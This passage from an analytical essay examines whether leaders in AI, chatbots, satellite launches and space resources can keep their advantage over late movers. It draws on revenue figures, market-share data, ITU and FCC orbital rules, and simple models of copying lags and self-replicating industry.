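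China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the performance gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. This is consistent with a lag of several months, because a small difference in scores can take a long time to make up. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.5 scored only about 5% higher than GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

### When being behind is good enough

Many customers don't need the best model. AISI estimated that hacking tasks both models always solved cost $12.50 each with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), companies were moving from premium models to cheaper Chinese ones before Kimi K3 came out. In July 2026, Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. The ranking overstates their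 popularity somewhat, because most Claude users, for example, don't go through OpenRouter.

Popularity gives Chinese developers less power than it might seem. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own computers doesn't have to pay the developer, and the developer can't switch the model off. But American laboratories lose revenue they could have spent on chips for their next models.

### Does racing ahead help the late movers?

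Arbel and Tokson argue that the idea of an AI race with China is mistaken, partly because a leader that speeds up also speeds up its competitors. Competitors learn from each breakthrough what is possible, and each new model gives them something better to distil. Arbel and Tokson accept that some leads last for decades, as in EUV lithography and stealth aircraft, but say these depend on factories and manufacturing experience. They say that America's lead before o1 rested largely on chips, data and money, but that afterwards algorithms mattered more, and Chinese laboratories could compete by inventing their own.

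The o1 case supports the claim that leaders help late movers. But racing can still increase a lead, because a fixed delay matters more when progress is faster, as in Davidson's model. Suppose that the leader improves by g units a month and a late mover reproduces everything after a delay of L months. The gap between them is then

gap = g × L.

If the leader advances one unit per month (g = 1) and the late mover copies each advance six months later (L = 6), the gap is 6 units. If the leader doubles its speed, the late mover's speed doubles too, but the gap grows to 12. To keep the gap at 6, the late mover would have to copy everything in three months instead of six. DeepSeek needed only four months to follow o1, but the measured lags haven't shrunk steadily since.

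The formula also matters if the leader wants to slow down, perhaps to work on safety. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) distinguish what Chinese laboratories could do with their own chips, people and data from what they get from the United States, for example by distillation or smuggling. If the laboratories depend mostly on copying, they will soon run out of things to copy when the leader slows down, but if they could have made most of the same progress alone, they would keep going and might overtake the leader. The measured lags would look the same in both cases.

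### What if the leaders stop sharing?

A laboratory can keep its best model for its own staff or a few trusted customers. Copiers then can't send it questions and may not know what it can do. Epoch AI warns that leading laboratories already withhold some of their most capable models, so measurements based on released models may understate the true lag. If withholding became more common, the true lag could grow without any change in the measured lag.

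Late movers might also lose access to one another's work. Several Chinese laboratories released open-weight models after R1, but Alibaba has recently shown signs of keeping more of its models closed.

Computing power could widen the gap too. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now called Z.AI) combined. Epoch AI thinks the gap between American and Chinese AI is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because of export controls and the difficulty of expanding Chinese chip production. Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, has said that the gap may be widening.

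Withholding a model is expensive, though, because a laboratory earns money by letting people use it. It also works poorly unless all the leaders do it. If three laboratories have equally good models and two withhold theirs, copiers can learn from the third, which also gets the other two's customers. Davidson's point about diffusion applies here too, because selling access is profitable for the company even if it shrinks the country's lead. Withholding a model also doesn't stop its researchers from changing jobs or hackers from stealing its parameters.

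### Can a copier pass the leader?

A company that only copies one leader will stay behind it by however long the copying takes. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that a model that learns to reason by imitating people can't easily do better than the examples they give it. The same should be true of a model that imitates a rival's model. Reinforcement learning can go further because it rewards correct answers, whether or not the teacher would have found them.

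A copier that learns from several leaders could do better overall than any of them. Suppose one leader scores 90 in mathematics and 70 in writing, and another scores 70 and 90. A copier that learned mathematics from the first and writing from the second might score 85 in both. It would beat each leader's average of 80, although it would be best at neither subject. The American agencies say that Chinese companies try to distil the best features of each leading model.

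Copying can also make it easier to innovate. A late mover that doesn't have to repeat the leader's research can spend its money on something new, as OpenAI did when it built on Google's transformer. But Epoch AI doubts that laboratories with little computing power will invent better methods faster than richer ones, which can run more experiments. Rivals can copy a late mover's inventions as well. DeepSeek published its training method for R1, so American laboratories with ten times as much computing power could use it. A late mover that overtook those laboratories would probably have to become as secretive as they are to stay ahead.

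## ChatGPT's users: network effects, data and switching costs

A late mover that has matched the leader's model still has to persuade people to use it. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the first mass-market AI chatbot, in November 2022, so it had the first chance to win them. Four mechanisms could turn an early lead in users into a lasting one:

- *Direct network effects*: the product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it, as a telephone does.
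- *Learning from users' data*: the company studies what its customers do and improves the product, which attracts more customers.
- *Switching costs*: leaving takes time, money or effort, so customers may stay even if a competitor's product is a little better.
- *Scale economies*: a company with more users can spread fixed costs, such as the cost of training a model, over more of them.

People often call data advantages and switching costs "network effects" too, but the three don't protect a leader equally well. A late mover has to bring over whole groups of people at once to overcome a true network effect, whereas it can overcome switching costs one customer at a time.

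### More users, but a smaller share

ChatGPT had close to 1 billion weekly users in July 2026, according to Hess (2026) in *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*, although OpenAI had hoped to reach 1 billion by the end of 2025. ChatGPT has since passed that number, less than four years after its release. Facebook took eight and a half years to reach a billion, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*.

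ChatGPT's competitors have grown faster. The table gives the research firm Sensor Tower's estimates for the end of May 2026, as reported in Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026).

| Assistant | Monthly users | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | over 1.1 billion | 46.4% |
| Gemini (Google) | 662 million | 27.7% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 245 million | 10.3% |

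ChatGPT had more than half of the market until January. The marketing agency Digital Applied (2026) estimates that ChatGPT's share has fallen by 18.9 percentage points since December 2024, so it was about 65% at that time. In the year to May, the number of Claude users grew more than fivefold.

These shares make ChatGPT's position look worse than it is. All three rows imply a total of about 2.4 billion users, which seems to be the sum of every app's users, so a person who uses two apps is counted twice. If a ChatGPT user also starts using Gemini, ChatGPT's share falls even though ChatGPT has lost no users.

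Late movers haven't all done well either. Grok, DeepSeek and Meta AI each had a share of less than 5%, and the three largest assistants accounted for 89% of the time people spent in AI assistant apps, according to IT之家's *数据机构：ChatGPT全球市场份额首次跌破50%* (2026). Grok does not have a large audience despite xAI's enormous data centres.

### Why a billion other users matter so little

A telephone network with 10 members can connect 45 pairs of people, and one with 20 members can connect 190. Someone who asks ChatGPT to fix a spreadsheet gets no such benefit from ChatGPT having more users. Arbel and Tokson also think AI products have few network effects.

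A chatbot is useful to its first user, while Facebook was of little use to people until their friends had joined. This may be part of the reason ChatGPT grew so much faster than Facebook. But the same is true of Claude and Gemini, so people could try them without persuading anyone else to move.

### When users' data gives a lasting advantage

ChatGPT's users could still help one another indirectly if OpenAI learned enough from their conversations. *Data‐enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2023) models competition between firms that use customer data to improve their products. It distinguishes *across-user learning*, where one customer's data improves the product for others, from *within-user learning*, where it improves the product only for that customer. Across-user learning helps a firm win new customers, while within-user learning only helps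 it keep existing ones.

A large stock of data is not enough for a lasting advantage. One important condition in Hagiu and Wright's *Is knowledge power?* is that more data must keep improving the product. A smart thermostat learns its owner's preferences quickly, which helps explain why Nest, the pioneer, soon faced serious competition.

To see how much this matters, suppose that n users' data gives a product the following fraction of all the benefit it could ever get from learning:

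v(n) = n / (n + K),

where K is the number of users needed for half of the benefit. The table compares a leader that has 1 billion users with a late mover that has 100 million.

| Users needed for half of the benefit | Leader | Late mover |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 99% | 91% |
| 1 billion | 50% | 9% |

A late mover with a tenth as many users as the leader gets almost the same benefit in the top row, but less than a fifth of it in the bottom row. The bottom row is closer to Sytsma's deployment loop, which depends on wider use continuing to improve the technology.

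The evidence suggests that chatbots have been closer to the top row. Anthropic's models are among the strongest available, although in May Claude had less than a quarter as many users as ChatGPT. ChatGPT's billion users have not kept competitors from making better models, though OpenAI might have fallen further behind without its users' data, and Claude's users may supply more useful data per person.

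A data advantage also requires that competitors can't get an equivalent. Hagiu and Wright point out that a rival can copy visible improvements without the data behind them, or find another source of data. AI developers have several other sources. DeepSeek trained R1 on problems with checkable answers, which don't require users, and a late mover can use distillation to benefit indirectly from what the leader has learned.

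Even a huge dataset can lack the data a product needs. Hagiu and Wright quote the founder of x.ai, which made an AI agent for scheduling meetings by email. He said that Google, despite its emails and calendars, had no useful data for this because none of it showed people negotiating with an AI agent. Similarly, OpenAI's records of ordinary chats may be of limited help in training agents that work unsupervised for hours.

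But agents could make data more valuable. A driver-assistance system needs far more data to go from 90% to 99.99% accuracy than to reach 90%, but the last few points are worth the most because mistakes can kill people. An agent that manages a company's payments also has to handle rare cases correctly. If only real customers produce enough of those cases, the AI company with the most agents in use could keep a data advantage that OpenAI never got from ChatGPT.

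### How quickly business customers move

Anthropic's revenue is the clearest evidence that a later product can grow quickly. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion a year later. *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that OpenAI's quarterly revenue was $10 billion, about 2.6 times the figure a year earlier.

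| Quarter | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | $1.4 billion | about $3.8 billion |
| April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion |

Anthropic's revenue includes sales that its cloud partners make, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partners' sales. This difference would explain the whole revenue gap in the latest quarter only if OpenAI's method excluded about 41% of Anthropic's revenue. It is an even weaker explanation for a twelvefold increase in a year.

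Anthropic did not take most of this money from OpenAI, whose revenue was also growing. The research firm Sacra reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. If that figure covers roughly the same period as the twelvefold increase, about three quarters of the latest revenue came from customers Anthropic already had. If the market is growing fast, a late mover can overtake a leader this way without persuading many customers to leave.

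Companies do switch, though. Ramp, which provides corporate credit cards, tracks AI purchases by more than 70,000 American businesses. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів*, reports that Anthropic passed OpenAI by 41% to 39% in May 2026 and led by almost 44% to almost 40% by July. Then OpenAI began to grow faster. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, credited OpenAI's new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and said that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had disappointed, given its price and the requirement to store customers' data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also links Anthropic's slower quarter to a period when its models compared less well with competitors' models.

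OpenAI's recovery did not last. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below its internal expectations. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that attributes this partly to the poor reception of GPT-6.2. Demand may also have weakened generally, since *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that AI spending by Ramp's customers rose only 1.65% in October.

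Ramp's data leave out many large companies and over-represent technology firms, which may switch more readily than others. But the lead in growth would probably not have changed hands so often if most business customers were locked in. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from metered use, so a customer can cut its spending without cancelling anything.

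Consumers also leave for reasons other than quality. Uninstalls of ChatGPT spiked after OpenAI made an agreement with the American defence department in February 2026, according to Nation Thailand's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*.

### Do more users make each one cheaper?

A large audience spreads the cost of training over more people, but every answer uses computing power. An extra user costs a social network very little and makes it more attractive to others, whereas a non-paying chatbot user costs more to serve and does not improve the product much for anyone else. OpenAI can earn something by showing non-paying users advertisements. Over 100 million of its users, or about one in ten, pay for the service.

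OpenAI's operating loss was $10.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $10.9 billion in the third. Adding revenue to the loss gives its total costs:

- Second quarter: $6.7 billion + $10.1 billion = $16.8 billion, or $2.51 for each dollar of revenue.
- Third quarter: $10.0 billion + $10.9 billion = $20.9 billion, or $2.09 for each dollar of revenue.

The fall from $2.51 to $2.09 is consistent with economies of scale. But these costs include research, so they don't show whether each answer became cheaper to produce.

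Anthropic's costs, by contrast, rose from about $0.91 to $1.03 per dollar of revenue. Nolan reports that the company mainly blamed computing power bought on short-term contracts, which costs much more than capacity it reserves years ahead. Part of the increase came from a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations. Growing quickly was expensive, but Anthropic still came close to breaking even, while a competitor with several times as many users had losses larger than its revenue.

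### How the next products could hold their customers

Chatbots have been easy to leave partly because people could type the same question into another one. A product that remembers its user's projects and preferences is harder to replace. This within-user learning improves the product only for the person it learns from, so it could help OpenAI keep its billion users without helping it win new ones. Users who switch can keep some of this benefit by asking the old assistant for a written summary of what it remembers and giving that to the new one.

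Default placement may matter more, but it most obviously benefits Google, a late mover. Google controls the Android operating system and the Chrome browser, and can put Gemini in front of people who never chose a chatbot. In September 2025 US judge Amit Mehta, who had earlier ruled that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search, barred the company from making exclusive contracts to distribute Gemini. He still allowed it to pay for default placement, so competitors with less money remain at a disadvantage. In December 2025 Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend rules that would have kept rival chatbots off WhatsApp.

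Mehta also ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors. *Data-enabled learning*, by Hagiu and Wright, argues that data network effects are usually weaker than ordinary ones and lead to less lock-in, and warns that forced sharing can hurt customers. This may be because companies offer low prices partly to attract users they can learn from, and have less reason to do so if competitors will get the data too.

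App stores could bring back real network effects. If many companies build services that work only inside ChatGPT, people will have a reason to choose it, and a larger audience will attract more services. A late mover would then have to attract developers and users at the same time.

For businesses, the strongest hold may come from agents that work with a company's private data. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, describes an August survey about the software that companies use to build and coordinate agents. Of the 75 companies that used OpenAI's tools, 52 named them as their main platform. Of the 45 that used Anthropic's tools, only 17 named those as their main platform, so many of the other 28 probably relied mainly on another supplier. The sample is small, but it suggests that companies often use several suppliers and that OpenAI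 may be better placed than its revenue implies.

Moving an agent to a new supplier means reconnecting it to files, accounts and approval systems, then checking that it still works. In *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, the consultancy Forrester advises companies to resist long contracts for similar reasons. The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud providers to help customers move their data to a competitor, but moving the data is only part of the work.

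Better AI should make the rest of the switch easier, because a late mover's agent could rebuild most of the connections itself. The customer would still have to trust the company's accounts to an agent with no track record there.

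## Starlink and the allocation of orbits

Late movers could win users from ChatGPT because using one chatbot doesn't stop anyone from using another. Orbits are harder to share, because two satellites can't occupy the same place and satellites on the same radio frequency can interfere with each other. SpaceX already operates most of the world's satellites through its internet service, Starlink, and plans to put AI data centres in orbit too.

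### What is scarce in orbit

Satellite operators compete for three things:

- *Radio frequencies*: two satellites that serve the same area on the same frequency can drown each other out, although narrower beams let more of them share.
- *Geostationary positions*: a satellite about 36,000 km above the equator circles once a day, so it seems to hang still and a fixed dish can point at it. There is only one such ring. If satellites on the same frequencies have to stay 2 degrees apart, it has room for 360 / 2 = 180 of them.
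- *Room in low orbits*: below about 2,000 km, satellites move across the sky, so an operator needs many of them for continuous coverage. They can collide, and debris from one collision can cause others.

The number of pairs that could collide grows roughly with the square of the number of satellites. *AI+ Space*, from the American think tank SCSP, reports that there were 1,500 satellites in 2019 and over 13,000 in 2025. The number of pairs therefore rose about 75-fold. Operators can steer satellites apart, but they have to do so more often as orbits fill up, and dead satellites can't move out of the way.

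### How a filing becomes a right

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, runs the treaty system for satellite frequencies on the principle of "first come, first served". A company can't apply to it directly, so a government does so on the company's behalf:

1. The government sends the ITU a description of the planned system, and the ITU publishes it.
2. The government negotiates with other governments whose earlier systems might suffer interference.
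3. The ITU records the frequencies in its master register, and later systems have to take them into account.

A government can file for frequencies years before anyone builds a satellite. According to New Space Economy, Chinese organisations filed for 193,428 satellites at the end of 2025. They haven't committed to building any, but anyone who later files for overlapping frequencies has to negotiate with them.

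The ITU's *Non-geostationary satellite systems* describes the deadlines that ITU members agreed on in 2019 to discourage such hoarding. The deadlines apply to low-orbit systems in certain frequency bands. The table shows what they would require of the Chinese filings combined.

| Time since filing | Share that must be in orbit | Number of satellites |
|---|---|---|
| 7 years | at least one satellite | 1 |
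| 9 years | 10% | 19,343 |
| 12 years | 50% | 96,714 |
| 14 years | 100% | 193,428 |

If an operator misses a deadline, the ITU recognises rights for fewer satellites. An operator with only 1,000 satellites in orbit after nine years, for example, would keep rights for at most 10,000. Countries therefore can't hold frequencies forever just by filing for them. But the first serious test comes only after nine years, which is a long time if AI determines who leads within the next five.

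Late movers have better protection in the geostationary ring. As it filled up, the ITU's members set aside positions and frequencies for every country. Most countries had no satellites, but each had one vote, so this is a case of late movers using their majority to keep a share, as Christiano hoped they could.

No country has a reserved place in low orbit. The ITU deals with radio interference, not physical crowding, so an operator can take up room there simply by launching satellites.

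### How launch deadlines favour the company with rockets

American operators also need a licence from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The FCC normally considers applications for the same frequencies together in a "processing round", so that the first applicant doesn't get everything. Its deadlines are usually tighter than the ITU's.

Amazon had until 30 July 2026 to launch 1,616 satellites, half of its planned Leo constellation, which will compete with Starlink. It was far behind and partly blamed a shortage of rockets. The FCC waived the deadline but took away Amazon's spectrum priority until March 2028 (Stan, 2026, *FCC gives Amazon Leo more time on satellite deployment but strips*). SpaceX had opposed giving Amazon more time.

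The deadline was meant to free frequencies for companies that would use them. In practice, such deadlines favour a company with its own rockets over one that has to wait for someone else's, so a company that is ahead in launching satellites can also get ahead in securing spectrum.

### Starlink and its Chinese rivals

Starlink had about 10,000 satellites and over 10 million customers in June 2026, according to notes on *Gavin Baker interviews SpaceX CFO Bret Johnsen at Mission Control* (2026). In January, the FCC approved another 7,500 second-generation satellites, raising the number of that type it allows to 15,000. It withheld approval for the rest of SpaceX's request because the new satellites were still largely unproven in orbit, according to Outlook Business' *FCC Clears 7,500 more Starlink Gen2 Satellites*.

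SpaceX wants another 15,000 satellites for mobile phones. Viasat, a competing satellite company, told the FCC that this would give SpaceX more ability and incentive to keep others out of limited orbits and frequencies (*SpaceX gets FCC permission to launch another 7,500 Starlink satellites*).

SpaceX made more than 95% of American launches in 2024 (Guenther 2025, *New PPI Report Warns that the U.S. Rocket Launch Market is Heading*). Launch counts ignore the size of the rocket, so mass is a better measure of who can fill an orbit. Musk has said that SpaceX launched between 80% and 90% of all mass sent up worldwide in recent years.

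China has two large competing projects, the state-owned Guowang, with about 13,000 planned satellites, and the Shanghai-backed Qianfan, with about 15,000. By the end of 2025 each had launched between 100 and 150 satellites, while Starlink had more than 9,000 in orbit. China filed for Guowang in 2020, so under the ITU's schedule it needs about 1,300 in orbit by 2029.

This lead doesn't let SpaceX take the whole market. Starlink can't legally serve customers in China without the government's permission, so Guowang and Qianfan have a protected home market even if they never catch up in orbit.

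### A million data-centre satellites

On 30 January 2026 SpaceX asked the FCC for permission to launch up to one million satellites carrying AI computing equipment, a constellation it now calls Starmind. The satellites would send data mainly by laser, through one another and through Starlink. According to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), SpaceX offered to use radio frequencies without protection from interference by others. It also asked to be exempt from the processing round and from launch deadlines.

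The FCC approved the constellation on 25 November and required SpaceX to launch one satellite by November 2033, 10% by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040 (Smith, 2026, *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*). These deadlines have the same intervals as the ITU's schedule, so SpaceX has 12 years to launch half of its constellation, while Amazon had six to launch half of its own.

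Amazon, Viasat and the American Astronomical Society opposed the application. The society fears that the satellites will spoil observations of the night sky. The Secure World Foundation, which works on the sustainable use of space, called for a review of the effects of launching so many satellites and having them burn up in the atmosphere. The FCC replied that effects on astronomy and the environment were outside its jurisdiction. The astronomers pointed out that no other licensing agency considers these effects either.

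Competitors have reason to worry about the particular orbits SpaceX wants. Many of its satellites would follow the line between day and night, where the Sun almost never sets. At an altitude of 1,000 km, a ring along this line is about

2π × (6,371 + 1,000) km ≈ 46,000 km

long. The satellites are huge, at 70 to 75 metres, according to Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. If they flew 10 km apart, one ring would hold about 4,600 of them, and a million would fill more than 200 rings. SpaceX can use several altitudes and slightly different angles, but so many satellites would leave less room for the eight other companies on Secure World's list of those planning orbital data centres.

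The licence doesn't reserve these orbits for SpaceX, which has to launch the satellites and keep replacing them. To do this it needs Starship, a very large rocket designed to be fully reusable, which was still making test flights in November 2026.

Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) includes a slow scenario in which SpaceX makes 1,095 Starship launches in 2031 and puts up 4 gigawatts of computing, or about 3.7 megawatts per launch. If each satellite used 100 kilowatts, a launch would carry about 37 satellites, and a million satellites would take about 27,000 launches. If they lasted five years, like Starlink's, SpaceX would then need about 15 launches a day just to replace them.

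An owner that stops launching satellites would therefore lose its constellation within a few years, much as an owner that stops buying AI chips loses its share of the world's computing power. In low orbit, the ability to keep launching is a more lasting asset than the orbital positions.

### Would computing in orbit be cheaper?

The main attraction of orbit is energy. A solar panel there produces three to five times as much as the same panel at a good site on Earth, and its owner doesn't have to wait for a grid connection. But the owner has to pay for launches and can't easily repair hardware.

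Launching a kilogram cost roughly $1,500 in early 2026. Forethought estimates that using each Starship ten times would bring this down to about $93:

($9 million for the rocket + $5 million for operations) / 150,000 kg ≈ $93 per kg.

The table gives its estimates for one gigawatt of computing over five years. The two cheaper orbital cases also assume that engineers can make the equipment lighter.

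| Location | Cost |
|---|---|
| Earth, power from the grid | $37.6 billion |
| Earth, own solar and gas power | $36.8 billion |
| Orbit, launches at $250 per kg | $48.2 billion |
| Orbit, launches at $100 per kg | $35.0 billion |
| Orbit, launches at $50 per kg | $30.3 billion |

Even the cheapest orbital case costs only about 18% less than the cheapest site on Earth. Computing hardware costs $25.6 billion in every row, so cheaper energy can't save much more. Land-based data centres therefore limit how much anyone can gain by holding the best orbits, just as the gas plant limited what the dam's owner could charge. Orbit would become much more valuable if companies could no longer get enough power on the ground.

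Other estimates are less favourable. Bain's *Orbital Data Centers Beyond the Grid* estimates that a 100-megawatt constellation would today cost roughly 50% more per kilowatt than a similar facility on Earth. Harper (2026), in *The $200/kg Threshold*, argues that at $200 per kilogram, launch costs would no longer rule out orbital data centres, but their viability would still depend on power, cooling, radiation and communications.

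Engineers also disagree about cooling. Space is cold, but a vacuum has no air to carry heat away, so a satellite has to radiate it. The heat that a panel gives off rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. A radiator at 77 °C (350 kelvin) gives off

(350 / 300)⁴ ≈ 1.85

times as much as one at 27 °C (300 kelvin). Hotter radiators can therefore be smaller, but the chips have to tolerate the heat. The consultancy BCG estimates that a 100-kilowatt satellite needs about 400 square metres of radiator, far more than today's commercial satellites have.

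Forethought is more optimistic. It thinks light carbon-fibre radiators could shed 13 to 28 times as much heat per kilogram as those on the International Space Station, and would make up only 2% to 5% of the total cost. Prototype panels have the necessary properties, but nobody has used such radiators on this scale. A reader commenting on *Will we really put data centers in space?* objects that satellites are much more complicated than buildings, and that cooling on Earth should be easier to improve. Both sides agree that engineers can cool a satellite, but disagree about how much weight and money it would take.

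Leaving failed chips unrepaired could cost more than cooling. Forethought assumes that 9% of the computing power fails each year, which leaves 0.91⁵ ≈ 62% after five years, while the panels and radiators for the dead chips go to waste. It also expects that links between satellites will at first be too slow for training large models, so orbital data centres would mostly run existing ones. It doubts that these data centres will provide a meaningful share of computing power before 2030, unless AI speeds up the work.

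### Could the United States shut others out?

In a November 2026 episode of Forethought's podcast *ForeWord*, Tom Davidson and Avi Parrack, a former Forethought researcher, discuss why Starship could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity, and whether the country could then stop others from following.

The 99% figure is plausible if Starship works. In Forethought's slow scenario, Starship could carry about 164,000 tonnes in 2031. The American share would then be about 99% even if all other countries together launched 1,660 tonnes. China's planned Long March 9, which is not due to fly before 2030, would carry about 150 tonnes per launch. If China launched one every week, the American share would still be about 95%.

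However, a 99% share doesn't by itself keep rivals out. A rival able to launch 1,660 tonnes a year could still put up about 2,000 satellites of 800 kg each year. To exclude it, the United States would have to fill the best orbits first or use force.

Parrack and Davidson discuss how force might work. Golden Dome, a planned American missile-defence system, would include interceptors in orbit. A rocket carrying satellites climbs much as a long-range missile does, so interceptors that can stop missiles might also stop satellite launches. If they could stop most of a rival's nuclear missiles, the rival would lose the protection that Winter-Levy thought would keep even a much richer country from dominating it. A rival that expected this would have a strong reason to act before the system was ready.

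Possible countermeasures include jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers and strikes on launch sites. A late mover that can't copy Starship could still respond by threatening to use them. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability to exclude others but refrain from using it.

They also ask whether a lead in space could make up for China pulling ahead in industry on Earth, and suggest that this possibility could shape a bargain between the United States and China even without a space race. China would have reason to make such a deal before Starship was flying regularly, while the United States would have reason to wait.

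How long the lead lasts depends on how quickly others can build reusable rockets. SpaceX showed that they were possible in 2015, when it first landed an orbital booster. Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, did not do the same until November 2025, despite having plenty of money. Forethought estimates that Starship's closest competitors are three to five years behind. That estimate may be too low if they take as long to copy Starship as Blue Origin took to copy the booster landing.

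The launch capacity would also belong to SpaceX, not the American government, and SpaceX has its own AI business. Another AI owner who wanted computing power in orbit would probably have to buy launches from SpaceX, a competitor. SpaceX has sold launches to Amazon for its competing internet satellites, so it doesn't always refuse rivals, but it can charge more when nobody else can carry as much.

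### Why the United States shared Intelsat

The United States once had a commanding lead in communications satellites and chose to share them through an international organisation, Intelsat. In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar propose Intelsat as a model for developing AGI.

Intelsat began in 1964 as a partnership between the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries. Members invested money and received satellite service, a return on their investment, and free access to inventions and technical data. The Europeans had considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they didn't have the technology.

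The American government had several reasons to share anyway. It was behind in the space race and wanted a quick success that would impress developing countries, which would have been hard with a system it had imposed on them. Its likely alternative was a monopoly run by the telephone company AT&T, which would have served mainly rich countries. It also needed foreign governments to allow ground stations on their territory and to vote to reserve radio frequencies for satellites.

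It gave up less than the word "share" suggests:

- It started with 60.1% of the votes, and the rules guaranteed that it would never have less than 50.5%, so nothing could pass without its agreement.
- An American company, COMSAT, managed the system.
- The most important decisions needed another 12.5% of the votes, so the United States had to win over some Europeans. For some of these decisions, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days, exactly what Canada, Australia and Japan had together.
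- It got the type of satellite it wanted, in geostationary orbit, where a few satellites could serve the whole world.

In return for these terms, the United States promised to renegotiate later. The new agreement took effect in 1973, capped the US share of votes at 40%, and began to move management away from COMSAT. By then Intelsat covered the world. It kept a near-monopoly on international communications satellites for over a decade, while its Soviet rival, Intersputnik, remained small.

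This was a good deal for the United States partly because it expected its lead to shrink. It gave up influence that it would probably have lost anyway, and it got its way when the important early decisions were made. An AI leader that expects its lead to grow has less reason to accept such a deal, as MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge. But America's allies have more to bargain with now than they did in 1964, because the United States can't make advanced AI chips without TSMC and ASML.

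## Sunlight, land and materials beyond Earth

A satellite in low orbit lasts about five years, so its owner has to keep launching replacements to hold its place. Resources further out last far longer, and nobody owns them yet. In his Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world, Davidson also argues that a country that is temporarily ahead could take control of these resources, especially sunlight. This second argument doesn't depend on accelerating growth.

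Earth gets very little of the Sun's light. Seen from the Sun, it is a disc with a radius of 6,371 km at a distance of about 150 million km, so it catches a fraction of

(6,371 / (2 × 150,000,000))² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about one part in 2.2 billion. An owner who collected a thousandth of the Sun's light would have about two million times as much energy as all the sunlight that reaches Earth. The usual proposal for doing this is a *Dyson swarm*, a huge number of solar collectors in orbit around the Sun. With enough raw materials, its owner could run far more chips and factories than everyone on Earth combined.

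### Two claims about taking new resources

Suppose a leader has only a quarter of the world's land and materials but produces 90% of its output because its technology is much better. If everyone stays on Earth, technology eventually approaches its limits, the others catch up, and the leader's share falls to roughly a quarter.

Suppose the leader and the others divide up the Solar System while the leader is still ahead, each taking a share proportional to its output. The leader gets 90% of a supply so large that Earth's resources hardly count. It then keeps about 90% of output even after everyone has the same technology. Davidson's first claim is that a temporary lead can become permanent this way.

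The late movers in the example are free to copy the leader, and for their size they take resources just as effectively, as the strategy-stealing assumption predicts. They lose because the resources are divided before they have caught up. A newcomer can overtake an older owner of AI chips within a year because the industry keeps making so many new ones, but latecomers can't catch up on sunlight this way because there is only one Sun.

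Davidson also claims that a leader might take more than its proportional share. If the race is winner-takes-all, a country with 60% of world output could end up with more than 90% of the Solar System. He finds this plausible but doesn't try to settle it. Without such a race, a country could not become dominant by taking space resources, though taking them would preserve any dominance it already had.

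### What a year's head start is worth

The best reason to expect a winner-takes-all race is self-replicating industry. Robots could mine an asteroid, build solar collectors from the material, and use the energy to mine more. If two owners start with equally large seeds that double every T years, and one starts D years earlier, its industry will be

2^(D/T)

times as large as the other's for as long as both keep doubling. If each owner keeps whatever its machines reach, they will divide the resources in roughly that ratio. The table shows what a one-year head start is worth.

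| Doubling time | Leader's industry compared with the follower's | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.15 times | 53% |
| 1 year | 2 times | 67% |
| 3 months | 16 times | 94% |
| 1 month | 4,096 times | 99.98% |

In one published plan for dismantling Mercury, each generation of collectors takes roughly five years to build. People who expect very capable AI think construction could be much faster. Mercury has a mass of about 10²³ kg, so an industry starting at a million tonnes (10⁹ kg) would need about 47 doublings to match it. At one doubling a month, that would take just under four years. After two years, the industry would still have less than a millionth of the planet's mass, and a rival might not take it seriously.

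A late mover can catch up by making a larger initial investment, but only if it notices early that it is behind and can launch the extra equipment. An online essay on competition in space estimates that a first mover's collectors could grow 80-fold in four years, so a rival who started then would need 80 times the original investment. If the first mover had spent $500 million, the rival would need $40 billion, only a little more than Colossus 2 had cost by June 2026. Several companies and many governments could still afford that. After another four years at the same pace, a rival would need 6,400 times the original investment, or $3.2 trillion.

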